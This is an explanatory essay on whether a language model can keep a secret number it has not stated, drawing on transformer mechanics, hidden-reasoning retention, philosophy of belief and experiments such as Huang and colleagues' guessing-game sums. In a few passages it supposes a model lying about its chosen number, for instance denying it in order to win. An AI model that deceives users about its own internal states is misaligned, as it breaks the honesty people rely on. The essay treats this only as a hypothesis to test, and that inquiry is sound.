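# Whether a language model can have a thought it has not expressed, and how to test it

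## The question, and where a language model could keep a thought

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to write their replies. Suppose a user types "Think of a number between 1 and 10, but don't tell me", and the chatbot replies "Got it". The user then asks "Is it 4?" and the chatbot replies "No". Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with almost exactly this exchange in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*.

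Between two people, this exchange would raise no questions, because the second player picked a number, remembers it and compares it with 4. It is not obvious that a language model did any of this, because "Got it" is also what usually follows such a request in written dialogue. What would make the model's reply true, and how could an outsider find out? Neither question depends on consciousness, since a number could be present in a program and affect its answers whether or not the program experiences anything.

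### Four explanations of one "No"

The model may have settled on another number, say 7, before the user mentioned 4. If so, it will answer "No" to 1, 2 and 3 and "Yes" to 7, describe its number as odd, and give 7 when the user gives up. The order of the questions makes no difference, so it would also have answered "Yes" if the user had started with "Is it 7?" A hidden commitment is a particular choice that is made before it is announced and fixes later answers in this way.

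The model may also have 4 and be lying, in which case it again has a hidden commitment, but its answer contradicts it. Signs of the 4 should then appear in notes the user cannot see, in the model's internal activity, or in its answers to questions where lying gains it nothing. The tester would also look for a reason to lie, such as an instruction to win, and expect fewer denials once that reason is removed.

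Alternatively, the model may have no number in mind. Its "No" is then a guess at what a player would say, and a safe one, since nine of the ten numbers are not 4. No chosen number constrains its answers, so if a tester made ten copies of the conversation and asked about a different number in each, the model might deny all ten or admit to three of them. Within a single conversation, its answers may still be consistent because the model can use its earlier answers to avoid contradictions. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that the model had chosen a number.

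Finally, the model may have picked 7 around the time it said "Got it" and lost the number by the next question. From then on, its answers would look like those of a model that had nothing in mind, and only a record from the earlier turn could distinguish the two. The chatbot's own account would not help, because a model that never had a number could also say it had forgotten one. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports five games against ChatGPT's voice mode, including one in which the chatbot said at the end that it had forgotten its number.

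It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the model's answers alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, where a model that fails either did not commit to a number or lied about it. It helps to know which of the four explanations are possible given how the model works, and that depends on what happens between "Got it" and "No".

### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list from the output of the layer below, using the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed during training. The intermediate results are called activations, and when researchers talk about looking inside a model, they mean examining these.

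Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the standard account. The layer converts its input into three sequences of vectors, called queries, keys and values. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to get scores, converts the scores into non-negative weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. The model's representation of "it" in "Is it 4?" can therefore include the information that the conversation is about a secret number between 1 and 10.

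After its last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. After "Is it 4?" it might give "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.08, and spread the rest over all other tokens. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The software adds the new token to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

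Testers cannot always remove the randomness from a model's output. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests whenever the model reasons before it answers, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says that requests can include the setting but that it has no effect.

The model stops running when its reply is complete, and no background process keeps track of the game while the user types. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the software has to resend the earlier messages with every new one. A person who is asked "Is it 4?" has been remembering a number since their last remark, whereas the model receives the text of the conversation, including its own "Got it", and calculates how that text continues.

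### Places to keep a number

A model's weights cannot store the number for one particular game, because every user shares them and nothing in a conversation changes them. They do hold general leanings. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested showed a bias towards 7 when they said "Yes" at all.

The transcript, meaning all the conversation text the user can see, is the model's main source of information about the game. The model could store a number there, but the user would see it.

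Some products have a memory feature that carries information between chats. ChatGPT's memory saves facts about the user to personalise later conversations, and the user can read the saved list. Kocakir and Ugurdag rule this feature out as a place to keep a secret because it is neither private nor meant to hold something for the length of a game. They had left it on in all five of their voice games, and it did not help.

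An application can also give the model a tool, a separate program that the model can call. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose one in which a server draws the number, stores it where the model cannot read it, and uses code to score every guess. A definite number then exists and determines every answer, but only the server has access to it. They also mention a simpler option, in which the developer puts the number in an instruction hidden from the user. The model then processes the number each time it replies, although it did not pick the number itself.

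This leaves two places where people suppose a chatbot is keeping a secret of its own. One is the text that many models now write for themselves before they answer, and the other is a store of intermediate results called the KV cache.

### What happens to hidden reasoning between turns

Hidden reasoning is text a model generates before its reply, usually out of the user's sight. It consists of ordinary tokens. A model asked to think of a number could write "I'll take 7" there and then reply "Got it". It still has the 7 at the next question only if the provider feeds that text back in.

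Until recently, language models usually could not use their reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, describes conversations in which the visible messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning tokens do not. Most of the newest models can use reasoning from every earlier turn, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and Google's *Thought Signatures*. For DeepSeek's models, this depends on whether tools are involved. The table gives the defaults for developers who use the models through a programming interface (an API).

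| Provider | Earlier reasoning stays | Earlier reasoning drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Older Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 models | Models before GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards, if the developer sends back the encrypted "thought signatures" | Any conversation from which the developer clears the signatures |
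| DeepSeek | Conversations with tool calls | Ordinary chat |

Developers can override Anthropic's and OpenAI's defaults. The GPT-6 models also support retained reasoning. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends the older practice of keeping the reasoning while the model works with tools and dropping it once the model has given a final answer.

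OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) states that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex both retain private reasoning as part of the conversation history. It also reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's standard software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old history instead of cutting it, the score rose to 38.3%. The figures do not separate the effects of the two changes, but OpenAI observed that the model spent less time before each action when its reasoning was retained, because it no longer had to work out the game afresh.

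A secret number can be lost in the same way. Under the older practice, a model that had written "I'll take 7" in its hidden reasoning would have only the visible text when asked "Is it 4?" This is the most literal form of the fourth explanation, and it was normal for reasoning models until recently. All 17 models in the experiment by Huang and colleagues predate the change. Kocakir and Ugurdag, writing in November 2026, still describe hidden reasoning as "often discarded", though they acknowledge that newer interfaces can keep it and note that nobody has documented what ChatGPT's voice mode does.

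A model's earlier reasoning may not always be available. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that only the model that produced a stretch of reasoning, and certain other models, can use it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If an application hands a single question to Opus 5.5 in the middle of a game, the interface leaves out the earlier reasoning, including any number chosen there. The reasoning is available again when the conversation returns to Fable 5.1. In a very long conversation, the provider may replace the early part with a summary, and the number then survives only if the summary includes it.

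Hidden reasoning can hold a number only if the model writes one there. Current models adjust the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the task, and "think of a number" is a very easy request, so a model may not write one down. A tester who wants to use hidden reasoning as evidence that a model has a number in mind has to check that the number is there.

### Two senses of "unexpressed"

A thought can be unexpressed because the user never sees it, or because no token anywhere spells it out. If a model picks the number 7 and writes it in its hidden reasoning, the thought is unexpressed only in the first sense, because the model has written the number down and will process it again as text.

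Each company decides how much of its models' reasoning to reveal. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface that returns only the final output unless the developer asks for a summary. DeepSeek returns the full reasoning to the developer in a separate field, and the developer decides whether to show it to the user.

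If a number is unexpressed only in the first sense, anyone who has the text can check for it by reading the text. It is harder to check a model that has produced "Got it" and no other token, hidden or visible. If that model has a number, the number can only be in its activations.

### Why the cache adds nothing to the text

The KV cache might seem to hold an unwritten 7 the way a person keeps a remembered number in their head. It stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the model uses to process each new token, because recalculating them every time would be slow. The cache grows with the conversation, the user cannot see it, and it consists of the model's own intermediate results.

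However, the contents of the cache depend only on the text and the model's weights. The keys and values of the first token are computed from that token and the weights, those of the second from the first two tokens and the weights, and so on. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a fixed model, the cache entry at position i is a function F(t₁, …, tᵢ) of the tokens up to that position. Randomness enters only when the software samples a token, and it affects the cache only through the token chosen. Anyone who has the full text and the weights can therefore delete the cache and rebuild it.

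*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) concludes that the cache of keys and values serves only to make a model faster. The keys and values are computed by fixed arithmetic from the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each token carries up through the layers. A system can therefore recalculate them when needed instead of storing them, without changing any output token.

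The lemma assumes that the same input always gives the same result. On real hardware, results can vary because rounding errors depend on how the machine groups its sums. But these differences are tiny and disappear whenever the software rebuilds the cache, so they are a poor place to store a number.

### Two identical conversations

Suppose Ana and Ben each open a separate chat with the same model. It has the same background instructions in both chats and writes no hidden reasoning. They type identical requests, and both receive the reply "Got it".

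The tokens and weights are the same in both chats, so the activations and the cache are too. If they encode a 7 in Ana's chat at this moment, they also encode one in Ben's. Two human players, by contrast, could have said the same thing while one had 7 in mind and the other 3. Suppose Ana and Ben both go on to ask "Is it 7?", and Ana gets "Yes" while Ben gets "No". The difference comes from the random draw that produced the answer after the question, not from different numbers that the model picked at "Got it".

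A run-specific choice is a hidden commitment that could differ between two conversations with the same visible text. People ordinarily make this kind of commitment, and most would take "Got it" to report one. A model can make one only if it writes the number down in some token. For example, Ana's hidden reasoning might contain a 7 and Ben's a 3, even though the visible replies are identical. Without hidden reasoning or a tool, the model is a transcript-only player, meaning that each reply depends only on the visible conversation and a fresh random draw. Baldelli and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about such players in games like Hangman.

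Kocakir and Ugurdag go further and conclude that an unwritten decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware". That is too strong, because it overlooks a second kind of choice, the context-fixed choice, which the preceding text and the weights fully determine. The request, the words "Got it" and the weights might together already determine that the number is 7. The activations at "Got it" would then carry the 7, and the model could use it through attention when producing later tokens. Deleting the cache would do no harm, since the rebuilt cache would contain the same 7. Ana and Ben would have the same number, as would everyone else who typed those words to that model and received that reply, and a researcher with the weights could in principle calculate it before the first guess.

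A choice fixed by the context can still differ from game to game. If the model had answered Ben with "Okay, I have one", his text would differ from Ana's, and the number that the text determines could differ too. Chance would then have selected the number through the wording of a reply that contains no digit. Nothing about the cache rules this out, but experiments would have to show whether any model does it.

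Even if the text determines a model's answers, the model may not have chosen a number. At temperature 0, every copy of Ben's chat would give the same reply to "Is it 4?". But the model might reply "No" to 4 and to each of the other nine numbers, and then no number would fit its answers. A tendency to name one number isn't a choice either. If the software sampled normally, and 60 copies out of 100 named 7 when Ben gave up while the rest named something else, the text would have determined only how likely the model was to name each number.

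## What philosophers require for having a thought

Suppose every copy of Ben's chat, and not just 60 in 100, named 7 when he gave up. This would show that the model was ready to answer 7, but not necessarily that it had been thinking of 7 since "Got it". Most people are ready to answer 25 if someone asks them for 17 + 8, but they are not thinking of 25 beforehand. Philosophers disagree about whether a thought requires anything more than this readiness.

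### A thought that begins at a particular moment

Philosophers usually describe beliefs, hopes and intentions as propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence such as "it will rain" expresses, and an attitude is a stance towards it, so one person may believe that it will rain while another fears that it will. In the guessing game, the proposition is "my number is 7". The player's attitude is closer to an intention than to a belief, because the player makes the proposition true by choosing the number.

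An attitude can be occurrent, meaning active right now, or standing, meaning available when needed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve's belief that birds are cute, which may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and is standing at other times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares this with the difference between "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is asleep, and "Corina is running a six-minute mile".

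When a human player thinks of a number, say 7, the thought starts as an occurrent one at some moment between the request and "Got it". The player doesn't have to concentrate on the 7 for the whole game. If the player looks out of the window while the opponent hesitates, the thought of 7 can become a standing state for a minute or two, until the next question brings it back to mind.

A model has no obvious equivalent of that minute. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. That works for "Paris is the capital of France", which a model learns in training and brings to every conversation, but not for the number in Ben's game, which the weights cannot store.

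Philosophers developed most of their accounts with standing beliefs in mind, and a secret number is a hard case for those accounts. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) often uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. The contents of the fridge make this belief true or false, and it affects where a person looks for beer, what they offer a guest and whether an empty shelf surprises them. A secret 7 is correct only because the player chose it, and it affects little besides the answers to a few questions. It also starts at a particular time, which matters because "Got it" implies that the player has already chosen.

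### Three standards and one model

A model might always answer "7" if Ben asked for its number, even though researchers find nothing that stands for 7 in its activations at "Got it". A representation of 7 first appears when the model processes Ben's question. Similarly, a pocket calculator shows 25 whenever someone enters 17 + 8, but it does not contain a 25 beforehand. Someone with the text and the weights could predict the model's answer before Ben asks, but that would not show that the model already represents 7.

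Representationalists hold that, at least in the central cases, believing something involves having an inner representation of it. Jerry Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in an internal "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a robot. To believe that water is H₂O, the robot must store a sentence with that meaning in its machine language and be disposed to retrieve and use it when someone asks what water consists of. By this standard, the imagined model is not thinking of 7 at "Got it", because it has no state with that content. Even if its activations did represent 7, that would not be enough if the representation had no effect on its answers.

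Dispositionalists look at what someone does and would do. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that a person who believes the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. Schwitzgebel builds on this passage, holding that a person believes something if they match the belief's stereotype closely enough. The stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people expect to go with the belief. These dispositions concern behaviour, conscious experience and further reasoning, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

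The stereotype for having 7 in mind would include every answer that a hidden commitment to 7 determines. A model that says 7 when Ben asks for the number, but also answers "No" to "Is it 7?", matches only part of that stereotype. Schwitzgebel describes a similar mixture in Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. In his view, once we have fully described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

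Schwitzgebel also allows for excuses. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may refuse to admit that he has any, and this does not count against his believing that it is in the fridge. The same excuse applies to a player who denies having 7 in order to win.

If a model would answer every question as a player who had 7 in mind would, a dispositionalist who counts only behaviour must say the model has 7 in mind, whatever its activations contain. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism gives no clear verdict, because it also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, and he presents it as an account of when to attribute beliefs to human beings. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his account and consider its additions small changes to the older theory.

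Dispositions are also a poor guide to when a thought began. If the weights guarantee that the model will say 7 in this exchange, then even before Ben opened the chat, the model was disposed to say 7 if he made the request and then asked for the number. A person who always picks 7 has the same disposition, but has not been thinking of 7 all along. A dispositionalist could count only what the model would say if Ben asked for the number now, with the request already made. The thought would then begin with the request, even if nothing corresponding to 7 had happened inside the model.

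Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, ask which thoughts an observer could attribute to a system from its behaviour. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do: from physics, from its design, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them, which he calls the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from physics or design but follows a pattern that the intentional stance captures. For example, a single belief, that a hurricane may be coming, explains why Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires together.

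If a model does nothing but answer "7" when asked for its number, an interpreter has little reason to attribute an earlier choice to it, because the rule "it says 7 when asked" predicts the answer just as well. If the model would also answer twenty questions about the number's size, factors and spelling, all consistently with 7, then attributing a 7 to it explains all twenty answers. The interpreter would make that attribution without looking inside the model.

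Dennett and Davidson accept that several incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. When the model has only answered "No" to 4, nine numbers still fit. Unless its possible answers to further questions fit one number better than the others, an interpretationist would deny that it secretly has a particular number in mind.

The standards therefore disagree about a model that would play perfectly as if it had 7 in mind but works out each answer only when the question arrives. Interpretationists and dispositionalists who count only behaviour would say that it has 7 in mind when it says "Got it", and representationalists would say that it does not. The behavioural standards are enough for predicting the rest of the game. But a model that says "Got it" is reporting that it has already chosen a number, and a model with no trace of a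 7 has not, so the representationalist verdict better fits what "Got it" means.

### Whether one belief can predict many decisions

If interpretationism is right, attributing a belief to a model should help predict what it does, which can be tested by experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine models in September 2026. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments in which one condition might have produced a higher average than the other.

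For every case, they gave each model 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a scale, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes, which they described in three ways. For example, they could tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, tell it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer it a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. For anyone who maximises the expected payoff, these are the same decision, because 4p is greater than 1 − p exactly when the probability p is above 0.2.

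Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient was ill. For each yes-or-no prompt j, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). They required βⱼ to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and they estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse.

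For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate for domains and descriptions of the stakes that were not used in the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

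A model's stated probability was also a good measure of its belief. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined. When the prompt described the decision as a bet, weaker models often required a higher probability before acting. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested for this effect, showed little of it.

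The study builds on a test from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) for beliefs that a model acts on but does not state. The test checks whether a model's actions are related to the truth in a way that its stated probability does not explain. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of disease to a whole group of patients, but recommends screening more often for those who turn out to be ill. Its decisions then depend on information that the 20% leaves out. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of this test to their inferred z, and found that the unexplained association in highly capable models averaged less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly uses a model's choices to infer which attributes of an option it prioritizes, and compares these with the attributes the model names.

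These results are strong evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their behavior, but weaker evidence that a model can keep a secret number. Every prompt about a patient included the patient's full profile, so the model could answer consistently by estimating the risk afresh each time, without keeping anything between answers. It has no comparable information from which to recover a secret number unless it has written the number down or the text already determines it.

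Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments is closer to the guessing game. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking for a probability. For each case, they sampled five stretches of reasoning and then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. The weights were the same throughout, so copies of one model came to hold different beliefs because of what each had written.

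### Criteria for a thought inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and change a model's activations much more easily than a person's brain activity. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

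Accuracy means the beliefs researchers read from the state are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. There is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if true beliefs do not help explain its success. But accuracy is not enough, because other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth in most test sets. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

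Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. A model that believes a sentence should disbelieve its negation, and rewording the sentence should not change whether the model believes it. Coherence is not enough either, since the property of being believed by most Westerners follows a similar pattern. Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The evidence on uniformity is mildly discouraging, because Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

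Use means the model relies on the state when it produces text, and researchers can test this by changing the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the belief.

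Three of these criteria apply well to a secret number. Coherence requires that a model that represents the number as 7 also represent it as odd, more than 5 and not 4. Uniformity requires that a method that detects a 7 also detect a 3, and that it work when the user words the request differently. Use requires that replacing the 7 with a 3 in the activations change the model's answer to "Is it 3?" from "No" to "Yes". Accuracy is harder to apply because there is no independent fact for the number to match. A tester could compare the number in the activations with the one the model reveals at the end, but that assumes the model reveals its number honestly.

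Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. A secret number must be stable, because a player whose number changes between questions has not kept one in mind.

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system, and facts about its surroundings if necessary, to list its propositional attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program whose log shows the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. For Ben's game, the log would need an entry such as "Intention: my number is 7" at "Got it". The idea goes back to David Lewis, who in 1974 described the task of working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about that person, whereas Davidson had allowed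 his interpreter only behaviour.

Finding a concept in the activations is not the same as finding an attitude. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". In the guessing game, a tester has to determine whether a 7 is active because the user has just mentioned it, because the model is considering it, or because it is the secret number.

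Chalmers discusses two kinds of evidence for what an inner state represents. One is information, meaning the state occurs when what it represents is present. The other is use, meaning the state affects later processing in a suitable way. Research on the board game Othello provides both. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed an activation pattern from "black on e4" to "white on e4", the network's moves changed to suit the new board.

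The Othello researchers knew the board position, so they could label the examples they used to train their probes. Nobody has such labels for a number that a model has not revealed. Apart from the missing labels, the guessing game is an easy case for a probe because there are only ten possible numbers.

Chalmers notes that a model's hidden reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer and omits much of what led to it, so the text can't simply be read as a log of the model's thoughts. But if the model writes a number there and later reads it back, that number can still determine its answers, even if the reasoning around it is inaccurate.

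Chalmers suggests using a broader notion of attitude that also covers simple systems. A thermostat, for example, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. He therefore does not need to show that a model has a mind.

### Arguments that models have no thoughts or meanings

Some philosophers think language models have no thoughts to find. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it does not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain why ChatGPT would not be rational on this view. A rational thinker mostly draws conclusions that its premises support, but a model's premises would always concern statistical patterns among words, which do not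 support conclusions about the world. Stoljar and Zhang allow that a model might reason correctly about words, but they do not think this helps much.

The secret in Hangman is a word, so a model whose thoughts were only about words could still have a secret in mind. Smolin and Wilder also found that capable models' decisions fit their probability estimates, which is evidence against the view that models are wholly irrational. But this consistency is only part of rationality, because a consistent model could still misjudge its evidence.

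Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers must be rational. A teacher who finds a faulty inference in a student's work does not conclude that the student made no inference. This shows that someone can reason badly and still be thinking. It is less convincing against the extreme case that Stoljar and Zhang have in mind, a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. The two sides disagree about whether such a system makes inferences at all.

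Gottlieb and colleagues propose that models, if they think at all, think only by association. One idea brings up another, as "Paris" may bring up "France", without serving as a reason for it. They count a connection as associative if only conditioning can directly change it. If a person eats lutefisk and vomits, for example, the smell will make them queasy afterwards, even if they learn that the fish contained poison. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training changes a model in much the same way. Repeated examples weaken old associations, and low ratings discourage unwanted replies.

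Conversation looks like an exception, because users can apparently give a model reasons. For example, a model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 will pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that acting on a reason requires believing it, that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, and that conversation does not change the weights.

This answer applies only to standing beliefs. If Chalmers is right that occurrent thoughts would be in the activations, every new message can change them. In their experiment with different stretches of reasoning, Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs, as measured by behaviour, changed while the weights stayed the same.

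Even a purely associative thinker could think of a number, because choosing one requires no reasons. The phrase "think of a number" might bring up 7 just as "Paris" brings up "France". Sticking to the number is harder, because the thinker has to compare 7 with whatever the next question mentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose she means the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, even though her listeners will take her to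 mean the cricket bat. They extend the point to language in general, because intentions also determine which conventions a speaker is following. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean a car's storage space in Britain.

If they are right, a model's "Got it" is neither true nor false, and the model cannot lie by saying it. The example of Sita makes a good case that intentions matter to what people say. The claim that models lack such intentions is more doubtful. One reply is that a speaker's words can get their meaning from someone else's intention. If Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat was meant, the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but models might do it all the time, since they learn language from what people have written.

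The claim also depends partly on what happens inside models. If a model had an internal state that selected the animal over the sports equipment and shaped its next sentences to fit, that state would do much of what Sita's intention does. Researchers can look for such states. Even if a model's "Yes" and "No" meant nothing, a tester could still find out whether a particular number determined which one the model gave.

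## A number between 1 and 10: adding up the chances of "yes"

A tester can check whether a particular number determines a model's answers by asking about all ten numbers and counting how often the model says "Yes". Huang, Sun and colleagues did this with 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (May 2025), which they revised in January 2026 and retitled *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*.

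Every trial began with the same two messages, both written by the researchers. In the first, the user asked the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. The second was a reply in the model's name, beginning "Got it!", which said that the model had thought of one. The researchers then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" in 200 separate trials, asked about 2 in another 200, and so on up to 10, for a total of 2,000 questions per model. They sampled the answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

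### Why an honest player scores 1

Suppose a player picks a number N between 1 and 10 before hearing the question and then answers honestly. The player says "Yes" to "Is it n?" exactly when N = n, so

P("Yes" to n) = P(N = n).

N always has exactly one of the ten values, so the ten probabilities on the right add up to 1, and those on the left must too:

P("Yes" to 1) + P("Yes" to 2) + … + P("Yes" to 10) = 1.

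An honest player's chances add up to 1 however they pick their number. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die has a 0.1 chance of saying "Yes" to each number, and someone who always picks 7 has a chance of 1 for 7 and 0 for the rest. Lying changes the sum, so a player who has a number but denies it 36% of the time, and is otherwise honest, has a sum of 0.64. A player without a number can have any sum from 0 to 10.

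Most of the models rarely answered "Yes". The table gives the sums for 15 of them and the number of "Yes" answers each sum represents.

| Model | "Yes" answers out of 2,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 0 each | 0 |
| o1-mini, QwQ 32B | 1 each | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 0.030 |
| o3-mini | 41 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 0.465 |
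| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 196 | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 217 | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 239 | 1.195 |

An honest player would rarely score exactly 1, because the score varies by chance with only 200 trials per question. The standard deviation of an honest player's score is at most √(0.9/200), or about 0.067. Llama 3.1 8B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored as close to 1 as an honest player could expect to. Llama 3.1 405B scored almost three standard deviations above 1, and the other models in the table scored far below 1.

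Huang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to think of a number. They discount lying because the models generally follow instructions and do not deliberately deceive. This is reasonable because nothing in the prompt gave a model a reason to lie, and the low sums are then good evidence that no number was determining the answers. The high sums are harder to interpret, because an ability to keep a number in mind would probably not vary so erratically between models. GPT-4o scored about 1 in its August version and 0 in the versions before and after, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model did better than the two larger ones.

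### Scoring 1 without a number

A player with no number who says "Yes" at random one time in ten also scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. Asking about a different number in each of ten copies of one game would show the difference, because a player with a number would say "Yes" in exactly one copy. For the random player, the chances are:

- no "Yes" at all: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- exactly one "Yes": 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387
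- two or more: 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 ≈ 0.264

So the random player's ten answers would fit a single number only about 39% of the time. The sum cannot show this, because it adds up ten averages, which don't measure whether the answers within one game are consistent with each other.

The chances of "Yes" can also add up to 1 when the model had no number in mind at the time it said "Got it!" Suppose it picks a number only after it is asked "Is it 4?", then compares the two and answers honestly. If the question does not influence the pick, the model's chance of saying "Yes" to each number is again its chance of picking that number, so the sum is 1.

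A model could also get a perfect score by imitating people. Across all ten numbers, the frequencies with which honest human players say "Yes" add up to 1, so a model that had learned those frequencies exactly could reproduce them. The models that said "No" to every number were therefore also poor imitators of human players, who sometimes have to say "Yes".

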